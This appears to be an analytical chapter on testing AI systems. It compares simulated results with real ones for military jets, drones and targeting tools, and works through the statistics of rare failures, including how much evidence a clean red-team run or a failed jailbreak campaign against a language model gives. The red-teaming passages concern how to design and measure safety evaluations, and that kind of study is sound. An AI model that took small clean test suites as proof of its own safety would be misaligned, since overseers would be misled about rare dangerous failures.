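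Testing in a second simulator is an inexpensive way to find software that depends on the quirks of the first. But two simulators can share errors, as the malware sandboxes seem to have done. Once developers have used a flight to correct a simulator, measuring the remaining gap with the same flight will make it look too small, so they need new flights to measure it fairly.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

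The best-known attempt to move AI from a simulator to a combat aircraft began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Eight companies entered programs in a series of knockout tournaments, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the trials ended in August 2020 with the winning program defeating an experienced F-16 pilot, who was also flying in a simulator.

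A simulated dogfight can give a program several advantages over a pilot. The simulator can give the program the opponent's exact position and speed, while a pilot has to keep the other jet in sight and judge how it is moving. Neither side can die in a collision, so a program can fly straight at its opponent to get a shot. The pilot also loses the physical sensations of flight, but is spared the fatigue of real turns at several times the force of gravity, which wouldn't tire a program.

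A program's faster reactions are an advantage in a real aircraft too. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, says the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and an AI takes a microsecond. A jet's engine and control surfaces respond far more slowly than a microsecond, but saving 0.3 seconds still matters because two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour get about 530 feet nearer in that time. Kendall also says the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", so the results may depend on the test's rules as well as on skill.

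In December 2022 four organisations flew their programs on the X-62A, with a safety pilot aboard. The programs controlled a real aircraft but fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major issues and "some differences compared to simulation-based results", but did not say how large the differences were.

By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. According to DefenseScoop, the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. This gradual build-up was a sensible way to avoid an accident, but it did not sample the situations that pilots would face in a war.

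The military did not say who won, as GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024) also noted. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Copp (2024) reported about two dozen similar flights between then and May 2024. Copp also reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but did not say how many fights the AI had won or what counted as winning. Outsiders cannot calculate the sim-to-real gap without win rates for matched simulated and real fights.

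The flights improved the simulator. Copp describes a cycle in which the software learns in a simulator, flies, and then returns to the simulator to learn from the flight data. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Copp that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update a program from flight data and fly it again within hours. Malcolm Cotting, the school's director of research, told Defence Connect that the data improved both the algorithms and the models of the aircraft.

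The school also tested software meant to keep an aircraft within safety limits whoever is flying it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights of the X-62A in September 2024 in which a human pilot deliberately pushed against those limits. The software passed all 14 test points. This result is stronger evidence than 14 routine flights would be, because the pilot was trying to make the software fail.

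### Real sensors and fights at long range

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the early X-62A flights did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. Later flights have begun to integrate real-world sensors. The table shows what was real at each stage.

| Stage | Aircraft | Opponent or target | Sensor data on the opponent |
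|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated | Simulated F-16 | Simulated |
| December 2022 | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| September 2023 | Real | Real F-16 with a pilot | No real sensor integrated |
| April 2026 | Real | Real aircraft | Live infrared |

In the April 2026 tests, AI agents used data from an infrared pod to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. An intercept is also a simpler task than a dogfight. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, says the Air Force will add a radar next.

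In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 from the operational fleet, modified so that a pilot can switch between human and AI control. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that AI systems routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range and that combat beyond visual range is the next step.

That step will probably be harder to simulate. A dogfight is largely a problem of geometry, limited by what aircraft and pilots can physically do, and engineers can measure how an aircraft flies. At long range, the result depends more on what each side's sensors detect, whether jamming works and what the enemy intends. An air force can measure its own radar but has to guess at much of the enemy's equipment. DARPA's program manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the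 confusion of war.

### The DASH exercises

The Air Force has also tested AI in a series of simulated battle-planning exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams get two weeks to build a tool for one part of a battle manager's job, and then military staff try it in a simulated battle. In the first exercise, in 2025, military staff and developers worked on prototypes meant to speed up battle decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. The Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

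The DASH-2 wargame, in July 2025, focused on choosing which aircraft and weapons to use against a target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes 45-minute simulations of an air attack, in which developers often sat beside the battle managers and used their feedback to improve the software.

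In one planning exercise, AI tools produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that led the exercise, said not all the AI plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports Claude's example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

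*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account by Henley, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. The two accounts are compatible, because human staff also make plans that would not work. About 70 percent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid. A single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent, though that figure is a forecast and not the result of a new run.

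The speed-up depends on what one counts. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold advantage per plan, and the Air Force reported a sixteen-fold advantage in its own summary. The larger figures leave out the time people need to check the plans. If 70 percent of plans were valid and each took two minutes to check, an officer would need about three minutes on average to find a usable one. That would be about five times faster than 16 minutes, assuming the officer notices every error.

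Later rounds used different tasks:

| Exercise | Task | With AI tools | Human staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; some not viable | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan a sequence of actions | Under a minute; best tools 97% viable | About 19 minutes; 48% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify targets, choose weapons and plan actions | 5 or 6 assignments in the time of one | 50 to 60 minutes per assignment |

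Henley reports the DASH-3 figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and they are much better than those from DASH-2. But the 97 percent is for the best tools, while the 48 percent is for human performance in general. The human figure may also be low because the job was unfamiliar. An Air Force battle manager in DASH-2 said his training had not prepared him to make full use of other services' weapons. Staff who planned such operations every week might do better.

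The DASH-3 simulator also did not fully model the weather. People added some weather effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. It is unclear from the published account whether the tools had to account for cloud when choosing an infrared weapon, so the 97 percent result is not evidence that developers had fixed the error from DASH-2.

In the MASH exercise, three tools from different teams passed their results to one another, so an error at any stage could spoil the final plan. If each tool were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right 73 percent of the time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports the speed-up but not the share of plans that were viable, because the analysis was still under way.

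The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during the battle, and that the organisers are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such scenarios are more realistic, but they make viability harder to score because experts may disagree about whether a plan is good.

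### Scores, rankings and lists of faults

A simulated success rate is most likely to hold in reality when the result depends on things engineers have measured, and when they have compared the simulator with real tests under similar conditions. A test of whether software can keep a jet above a minimum altitude could well meet both requirements. A simulator that matches the aircraft at one speed and altitude may still be wrong at others, so evaluators should check it near the limits of the conditions in which they plan to use the system.

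When a simulator is too easy for every program by about the same amount, it overstates their scores but still ranks them correctly. Suppose three programs win 90, 80 and 70 percent of simulated fights and 75, 65 and 55 percent of real ones. A developer could safely pick the program with the highest simulated score. But if that program had exploited a flaw in the simulator and won only 50 percent of real fights, it would be the worst choice. A developer who flew only that program would learn that it did worse than in the simulator, but not that the others were better, so it is worth flying at least one lower-ranked program as well.

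A simulator may be useful mainly for finding faults when the outcome depends on an enemy's decisions, or on referees' judgement as in many of the wargames that RAND studied. For example, planners do not need to know how often it will be cloudy to see from the infrared weapon in DASH-2 that the tool should check the weather. Some faults will be errors in the simulator, so developers should confirm them before redesigning anything. Finding few faults is weak evidence that a system is ready, because a simulator cannot reveal a weakness to conditions it does not include.

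## Hardware, radio links, records and operators

The accuracy of a drone's AI model is only one factor in whether a mission succeeds. A real drone needs a working motor, a radio link and a crew before the model has anything to recognise. In simulation, the drone launches every time unless the simulation's designers include launch failures.

### The mission-success calculation

Suppose a drone launches successfully on 80 percent of attempts, its radio link works on 60 percent of missions, the weather is clear enough for its camera on 80 percent, and its software recognises the target 95 percent of the time. The mission needs all four. If the failures are independent, then:

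mission success = launch × link × weather × recognition = 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.3648

The drone succeeds on about 36 percent of missions, and improving its recognition would help least. A perfect recogniser would raise the success rate only to 38 percent, while a radio link that worked 90 percent of the time would raise it to 55 percent.

Failures are often not independent. With the same four rates, mission success could be as low as 15 percent if no mission had more than one failure, or as high as 60 percent if the other failures occurred only on missions where the link also failed. An enemy with few jammers might save them for clear days, when drones are most dangerous. If the link failed only in good weather, mission success would fall from 36 to 30 percent.

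Dependence matters even more when a commander sends several drones. If three drones each had an independent 36 percent chance of a hit, the chance of at least one hit would be 74 percent. But jamming and cloud usually affect every drone in the area. If all three share the same link conditions and weather, and only launch and recognition vary between them, the chance falls to 47 percent. Sending ten more would barely help, because the link and the weather are both good on only 48 percent of missions.

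A hit rate also depends on which attempts an evaluator counts. If this crew planned 100 missions, it would score about 36 hits, a rate of about 36 percent. Counting only the 80 or so drones that launched gives 46 percent, and counting only those that launched, kept their link and had clear weather gives 95 percent. All three rates are correct, but a commander can use only the first to work out how many drones to order.

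### The HX-2 in Ukraine

The HX-2 is a 12-kilogram drone that flies into its target and explodes. Its maker, the German company Helsing, is supplying thousands to Ukraine with German government money. Bloomberg obtained a presentation on Helsing's drones that a unit of Germany's defence ministry prepared in November 2025. According to Kyiv Post's summary of Bloomberg's report, only 25 percent of the HX-2s were able to launch in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment. The published accounts do not give the number of drones, so the figure could be based on four drones or 100.

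The presentation also recorded that the drones lacked the components for three promised AI functions: midcourse guidance (steering the drone towards the target area), terminal guidance (steering it on its final approach) and visual target acquisition (finding the target in the camera image).

Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation and denied that the HX-2 had a high failure rate at take-off. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved the document. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk) reports that the company called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" and said it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front.

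Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt, says Ukraine told the German ministry that the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 cases, or about 36 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 65 percent. Multiplying the hit rate by the 25 percent launch rate would be a mistake, because the 14 cases may come from other flights and may already include failed launches.

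Helsing told Militarnyi that the HX-2 had consistently hit close to 100 percent of its targets in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Chance alone cannot explain the difference, since even a drone that hit 80 percent of the time would score five or fewer hits out of 14 less than once in 2,000 tests. If both figures are accurate, the conditions, the drones or the way people counted hits must have differed. Die Welt mostly blames causes other than Russian air defences, including unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

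DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a drone mission near Pokrovsk that March. The crew picked a day with a good forecast. When the launch order came, the drone's motor did not start. The drone also had trouble connecting to its ground station, which a sergeant said happened occasionally with this type. It took off on the second attempt, but the sky had clouded over and the pilot had difficulty navigating, so the crew aborted the flight.

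On its next deployment, the same crew hit a truck. DW's reporter was no longer there, but the soldiers showed video from a reconnaissance drone and credited the better weather. One failure and one success cannot establish a hit rate, but the failed flight shows how several faults can affect one mission. If a crew records only the final cause, cloud in this case, its records will understate how often the motor and the link cause problems.

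The crew's commander told DW that the HX-2 can find targets by itself and, once the pilot confirms one, fly the rest of the way without help. It cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed. At least some of the functions missing from the November presentation therefore seem to have been working by the time of DW's report. The faults in these accounts say very different amounts about the quality of the AI:

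| Reported problem | Type of problem | Evidence about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catapult faults, motor that did not start | Mechanical or electrical | None |
| Three AI functions absent | Missing software or components | None about accuracy, because there was nothing to test |
| Unstable video, lost link to the operator | Radio | Little, unless onboard guidance was present and should have taken over |
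| Limited target acquisition | Camera, software or both | Possibly some |
| Difficulty navigating under cloud | Weather, perhaps combined with software | Possibly some |

Whoever promised the software and did not deliver it has still failed. A buyer who paid for terminal guidance and did not get it has a weaker weapon, however good the guidance Helsing might install later.

Experience with the older HF-1, which Helsing developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer, suggests that early results can improve. The sergeant told DW that the HF-1 also did poorly at first, but that Helsing responded to feedback and the drone has now hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk. This account comes from one unit and doesn't include the number of flights. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and the company did not answer a question in April about the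 HX-2's current hit rate.

More recent news is better for the company. In October, Rozouvan (2026) reported rising demand among Ukrainian units in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*. In November, the HX-2 completed trials with live warheads at Meppen in Germany, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Germany's firm orders so far cover only the drones needed to qualify the design. Demand from soldiers who can compare the drone with others is encouraging, but units may also want more drones because they are short of weapons or because Germany is paying. A successful warhead trial shows that the drone can deliver a working explosive on a test range, but not how often it would do so against Russian jamming.

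### Anduril's crashes and stalled boats

Anduril, an American defence company, has had similar problems. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes two crashes of its Altius attack and reconnaissance drone. In one, the drone fell 2.4 kilometres over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spun out of control during US Army training in Germany in January 2025. In another exercise, a software fault stopped several of the company's drone boats, and crews had to tow them to shore.

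The boats can be less reliable as a fleet than they look because they share software. If each of five boats had an independent 5 percent chance of failing on an outing, all five would fail together about once in 3.2 million outings. With a 5 percent chance per outing of a software fault that stops every boat, all five would fail together once in 20. Testing boats one at a time might not reveal such a fault, especially if it appears only when they exchange messages.

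A drone crash caused by a loose wire needs a different repair from one caused by a bad autopilot decision, but incident records can label both as AI failures. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* contains press coverage collected by an automated monitor that the intergovernmental organisation runs. Its AI-generated labels class the crashes as malfunctions of AI systems because the drones use AI, which does not help readers distinguish between the two kinds of cause. The labels also class some reports of the same crashes as "incidents", meaning that harm occurred, and others as "hazards", meaning that it might. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

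Anduril replied that failures in testing are part of development. It runs thousands of tests a year and says "we do fail … a lot". In one case, routine checks found a software problem that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. The company also says that it found and fixed the cause of the Ghost X spin, and that soldiers then used the aircraft successfully in the exercise.

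This is a reasonable defence of having failures in tests. A company that never crashed a prototype would probably be testing it too gently, and outsiders who hear about three crashes cannot calculate a failure rate without the number of flights. But Anduril's thousands of tests do not give a failure rate either, which weakens its case. One good flight after a repair also does not always prove that the repair worked. If a fault had appeared on one flight in 20, the next flight would have a 95 percent chance of going well even if the engineers had changed nothing. If the fault had appeared at every launch, one clean launch would be strong evidence of a fix.

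The argument also does not cover failures in combat. Anduril acknowledges that Altius and Ghost struggled early in the Ukraine war, when jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of 10 to 15 percent. That range describes drones in general and was not measured for either product. The company sent engineers to work beside Ukrainian units and redesigned Ghost as the Ghost X, which it says later met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government tests with electronic warfare. It also says a US brigade with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" in an exercise, but Chomsky does not say how effectiveness was measured.

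### Jamming and onboard guidance

Electronic warfare attacks the signals a drone may need, such as satellite signals to find its position and a radio link to receive commands and send video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. Spoofing, a more elaborate attack, sends false satellite signals that make the drone miscalculate its position.

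A jammer near the target gains an advantage over the drone's operator as the drone approaches. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 30 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 3 kilometres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is 100 times stronger than the operator's. Operators can respond with directional antennas and frequency changes, and the enemy can then adapt its jammers. A link that works all day on a test range without jamming may therefore fail in the last few kilometres of a real attack, which is one reason military testers use ranges with jamming.

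Three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the links between Helsing's drones and their operators, according to Kutielieva and Balachuk. The crew commander interviewed by DW also said the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare.

Onboard guidance is supposed to reduce this weakness. A drone that can follow a target with its own camera needs a link only until the operator has confirmed the target. In the invented example, suppose the software can finish 70 percent of the missions on which the link fails. The link factor then rises from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88. AI would have raised mission success from 36 to 54 percent with no change in the 95 percent recognition score.

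Recent attacks on Kyiv suggest this advantage is real. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says two electronic warfare systems protect the city. One stops Russia's Shahed attack drones from navigating by GPS and the other blocks radio-controlled ones, but drones with autonomous guidance still get through. On 2 December 2026, an attack on Kyiv and its surroundings killed at least nine people.

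Beskrestnov does not say how many drones of each type Russia launched or how many arrived, so his statement does not show how large the advantage is. He also says the autonomous drones are hitting the city practically "at random". A drone can withstand jamming without being accurate, and whether that counts as success depends on its purpose. An inaccurate drone can still kill people in a large city, but it would probably miss a truck on a road.

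Camera guidance can also fail when fog, darkness or smoke hides the landmarks and targets that the software needs. In the example, the software might finish 70 percent of jammed missions in clear weather but only 20 percent in mist. An army that replaced its radio links with cameras would then be less vulnerable to jamming but more vulnerable to bad weather. Testers need to measure the effects of jamming and weather together, because a drone that passes a jamming test on a sunny day and a fog test with a working link could still fail when both occur at once.

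### Out-of-date records and the Minab strike

Even if the sensors, links and model all work, a system can recommend the wrong action because a record is out of date. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the army moved out years ago and a clinic moved in. Software that ranks targets from the database may handle the entry as its designers intended and still recommend attacking the clinic.

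An accuracy test can miss this error if evaluators use the same database as the answer key, because the software's answer, "barracks", matches the key and counts as correct. To find the error, they would need newer evidence from another source, such as recent photographs. Checking a random sample of 200 records this way would show roughly how many records in the database are out of date, but it would miss most of the individual errors.

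On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian officials said the attack killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them schoolchildren. Records are central to accounts of the attack, but the role of AI is much less certain than many retellings suggest.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission said US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, and had failed to update their targeting information or confirm that the building was a military objective. It found no evidence that anyone was using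 the school for military purposes. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a missile that had missed the neighbouring military compound.

The US government rejected the report. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, notes that the government has not directly accepted responsibility, although in May the admiral in charge of US forces in the region told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than criminal courts require. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission could have done more to make its case convincing.

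The more detailed explanations come from journalists' accounts of a Pentagon inquiry that was still unpublished in late October. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

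EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the inquiry. They said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven, the US targeting platform, listed it among its recommended targets. They also said some personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

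The UN mission describes intelligence that a particular commander was present, while the press reports emphasise an old label on the building. Both accounts could be true, since a false report about a commander might seem more plausible if the database already listed the site as military. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell which information persuaded the people who approved the attack.

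The published evidence does not establish that an AI error caused the strike. If the database was wrong and the analyst's note sat in a separate system, Maven may have had no data showing that the building was a school. People could have made the same mistake from the same records without AI. But AI may have made the mistake harder to catch by producing targets faster than staff could check them. Earlier reports said Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If each needed 30 minutes of careful checking, checking them all would take 500 hours, or 25 hours for a team of 20. It is unclear whether the military carried out an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

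Some targeting experts think more AI would help, for example by comparing each target with public maps and alerting a person when the two don't match. This check might have identified the school if the maps showed it and someone had time to read the alert.

### Operators and users

Human review removes only the errors the reviewer notices. Suppose 20 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors leaves two, but one who catches 30 percent leaves 14. If all 20 errors come from old records and the reviewer checks the recommendations against the same database, all 20 will remain. An organisation that assumes its software and staff make mistakes independently may therefore greatly underestimate how many bad decisions it will make.

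Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that stress can make such biases worse, and that language models can make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation by inventing a justification for it. It recommends examining operators before they use such systems in lethal operations, and certifying whole units regularly. Evaluators can measure the bias by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the operators catch. The test works best under a normal workload, because operators who have an hour for each case may catch errors they would miss in two minutes.

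Users can also fail to benefit from good advice. The clearest evidence comes from the randomised medical trial, led by researchers at Oxford, that Raman and colleagues reanalysed. The researchers gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what condition the person described might have. Some participants could consult a language model, and a control group could not. The models did well on the full scenarios by themselves, but the people who used them did no better than the control group.

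Nobody was jamming a signal or trying to deceive the models. A patient may leave out a symptom because it seems unimportant, whereas a doctor would usually know which symptoms to ask about. A model may also mention the right condition alongside several wrong ones, leaving the patient to choose.

The steps that Raman and colleagues measured can be written in the same form as the drone calculation. The first factor is the models' accuracy on the full scenario, and the others are the fractions of it that survived patients' own wording, a conversation and real users' decisions:

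0.95 × 0.87 × 0.77 × 0.53 = 0.34

The last factor matters least. If the other factors stayed the same, a model that was always right on the full scenario would raise users' accuracy only from 34 to 36 percent. A newer model might also improve the other factors by asking about missing symptoms and explaining why one condition is more likely than another. Its developers would have to test it with patients to find out, because scores on the full scenarios are already too high to show much improvement.

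## Sample size, clean results and rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, a test of 520 requests will produce no dangerous answers about 95 percent of the time. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day would give about 100,000 dangerous answers daily.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and evaluators test it on n independent cases. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. To find out how high p could be without making a clean result surprising, evaluators usually set this chance to 5 percent:

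(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system passes all of n independent tests, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all has an upper limit of about 0.6 percent, or one failure in 174. Every attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in 129 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 2.3 percent.

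The limit means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would come out clean. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. The chance that this particular system is below the limit isn't necessarily 95 percent, because that chance depends on what evaluators knew beforehand.

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Developers cannot bring the limit back down by fixing the failure and rerunning the same test, because a fair second result requires new cases.

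### Miles without a death

RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used this reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To put the 95 percent upper limit at that rate, the cars would need to drive this far without a death:

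3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time.

The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. The test is also hard to pass. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cover that distance without a death only 5 percent of the time, and cars twice as safe would do so 22 percent of the time.

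Showing that driverless cars are better than people can take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same fleet would take about 500 years to drive that far. More common events need far less driving. If the fleet had no reported injuries, it could show in two months that it matched the human injury rate.

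Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 2016 figure. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. Chance could turn an expected eight crashes into three, but it is very unlikely to explain a drop from 58.

The same data are much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo groups with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo gathered its evidence by running a ride-hailing service, which supports Kalra and Paddock's view that developers cannot drive enough miles before release. Companies also usually change their software while they accumulate those miles.

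### The evidence in a clean result

An upper limit shows how bad a system could be. Evaluators may also want to know how far a clean result should change their opinion of a model. Kaur, in the July 2026 analysis of red-team evaluations, compares two possibilities: an unsafe model that fails at rate p_u, and a safer one that fails at rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the unsafe model would pass every test, divided by the chance that the safer one would:

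Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the safer model fails on one in 2,000. The unsafe model would pass all 520 prompts 59.4 percent of the time, and the safer one 77.1 percent of the time, so Λ is 0.77. An evaluator who began with even odds would now put the chance that the tested model is unsafe at 44 percent.

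Suppose the model fails once. The unsafe model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt, and the other 519 passes again multiply the ratio by about 0.77. The ratio is 2 × 0.77 = 1.54, and the chance that the model is unsafe rises to 61 percent. Kaur measures such changes in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result shifts the odds 0.375 bits toward safe, and the result with one failure shifts them 0.625 bits toward unsafe.

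As failures become rarer, even the unsafe model passes almost every time. For small rates, Λ is approximately e^(−n(p_u − p_s)). If n is fixed while both rates shrink, the exponent approaches 0 and Λ approaches 1. The table applies Kaur's formulas to 520 prompts, starting from even odds and assuming that the safer model fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Chance it is the unsafe model after no failures | Chance it is the unsafe model after one failure |
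|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 67% |

One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the unsafe model's failure rate is below (ln 2)/n, or about one in 750 for this test. Kaur notes that the clean result is stronger evidence above that rate. In the first two rows, however, both results favour the safer model. An unsafe model that fails on one prompt in 100 would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so even a single failure is evidence for the safer model.

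These figures compare two failure rates, but sometimes evaluators need to know whether a model can do something at all, such as give working instructions for a weapon. One reproducible failure nearly settles that question, while a clean result is very little evidence that the model can't do it.

Rarer failures require more prompts. To cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of ten, evaluators need 458 clean results if the unsafe rate is one in 100, but 46,049 if it is one in 10,000. The factor they need depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, an evaluator who starts with even odds should ask for a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is one in 100 and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

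Kaur examined eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Most were big enough to give useful evidence about failures that occur once in 100 prompts, but all were far too small for failures that occur once in 10,000. The suites were also poor at showing that one model is safer than another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23 percent.

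### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

A better test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert's attack campaign would break 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. At the rates in the worked example, getting that much evidence would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. If the campaign would instead break 85 percent of acceptable models, the ratio is two-thirds. If it would break both kinds equally often, the ratio is 1, and a failed campaign is no evidence of safety, however skilled the attacker.

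An attack success rate is therefore not enough to judge a test. Evaluators can estimate q₁ by trying the procedure on a model they know is unsafe, which is called a positive control. The single attack template that never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, would have failed this check. Estimating q₀ is harder because evaluators first need a model they are confident is acceptable.

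### What counts as one trial

The rule of three requires independent trials, and evaluators can easily overcount them. Suppose five experts each send a model 100 prompts, revising each prompt based on the last answer, and no prompt succeeds. Treating these as 500 trials gives an upper limit of 0.6 percent on the chance that a prompt succeeds. But each expert's prompts depend on one another, so Kaur would count five trials, one for each expert's campaign. The upper limit on the chance that a campaign succeeds is then 45 percent.

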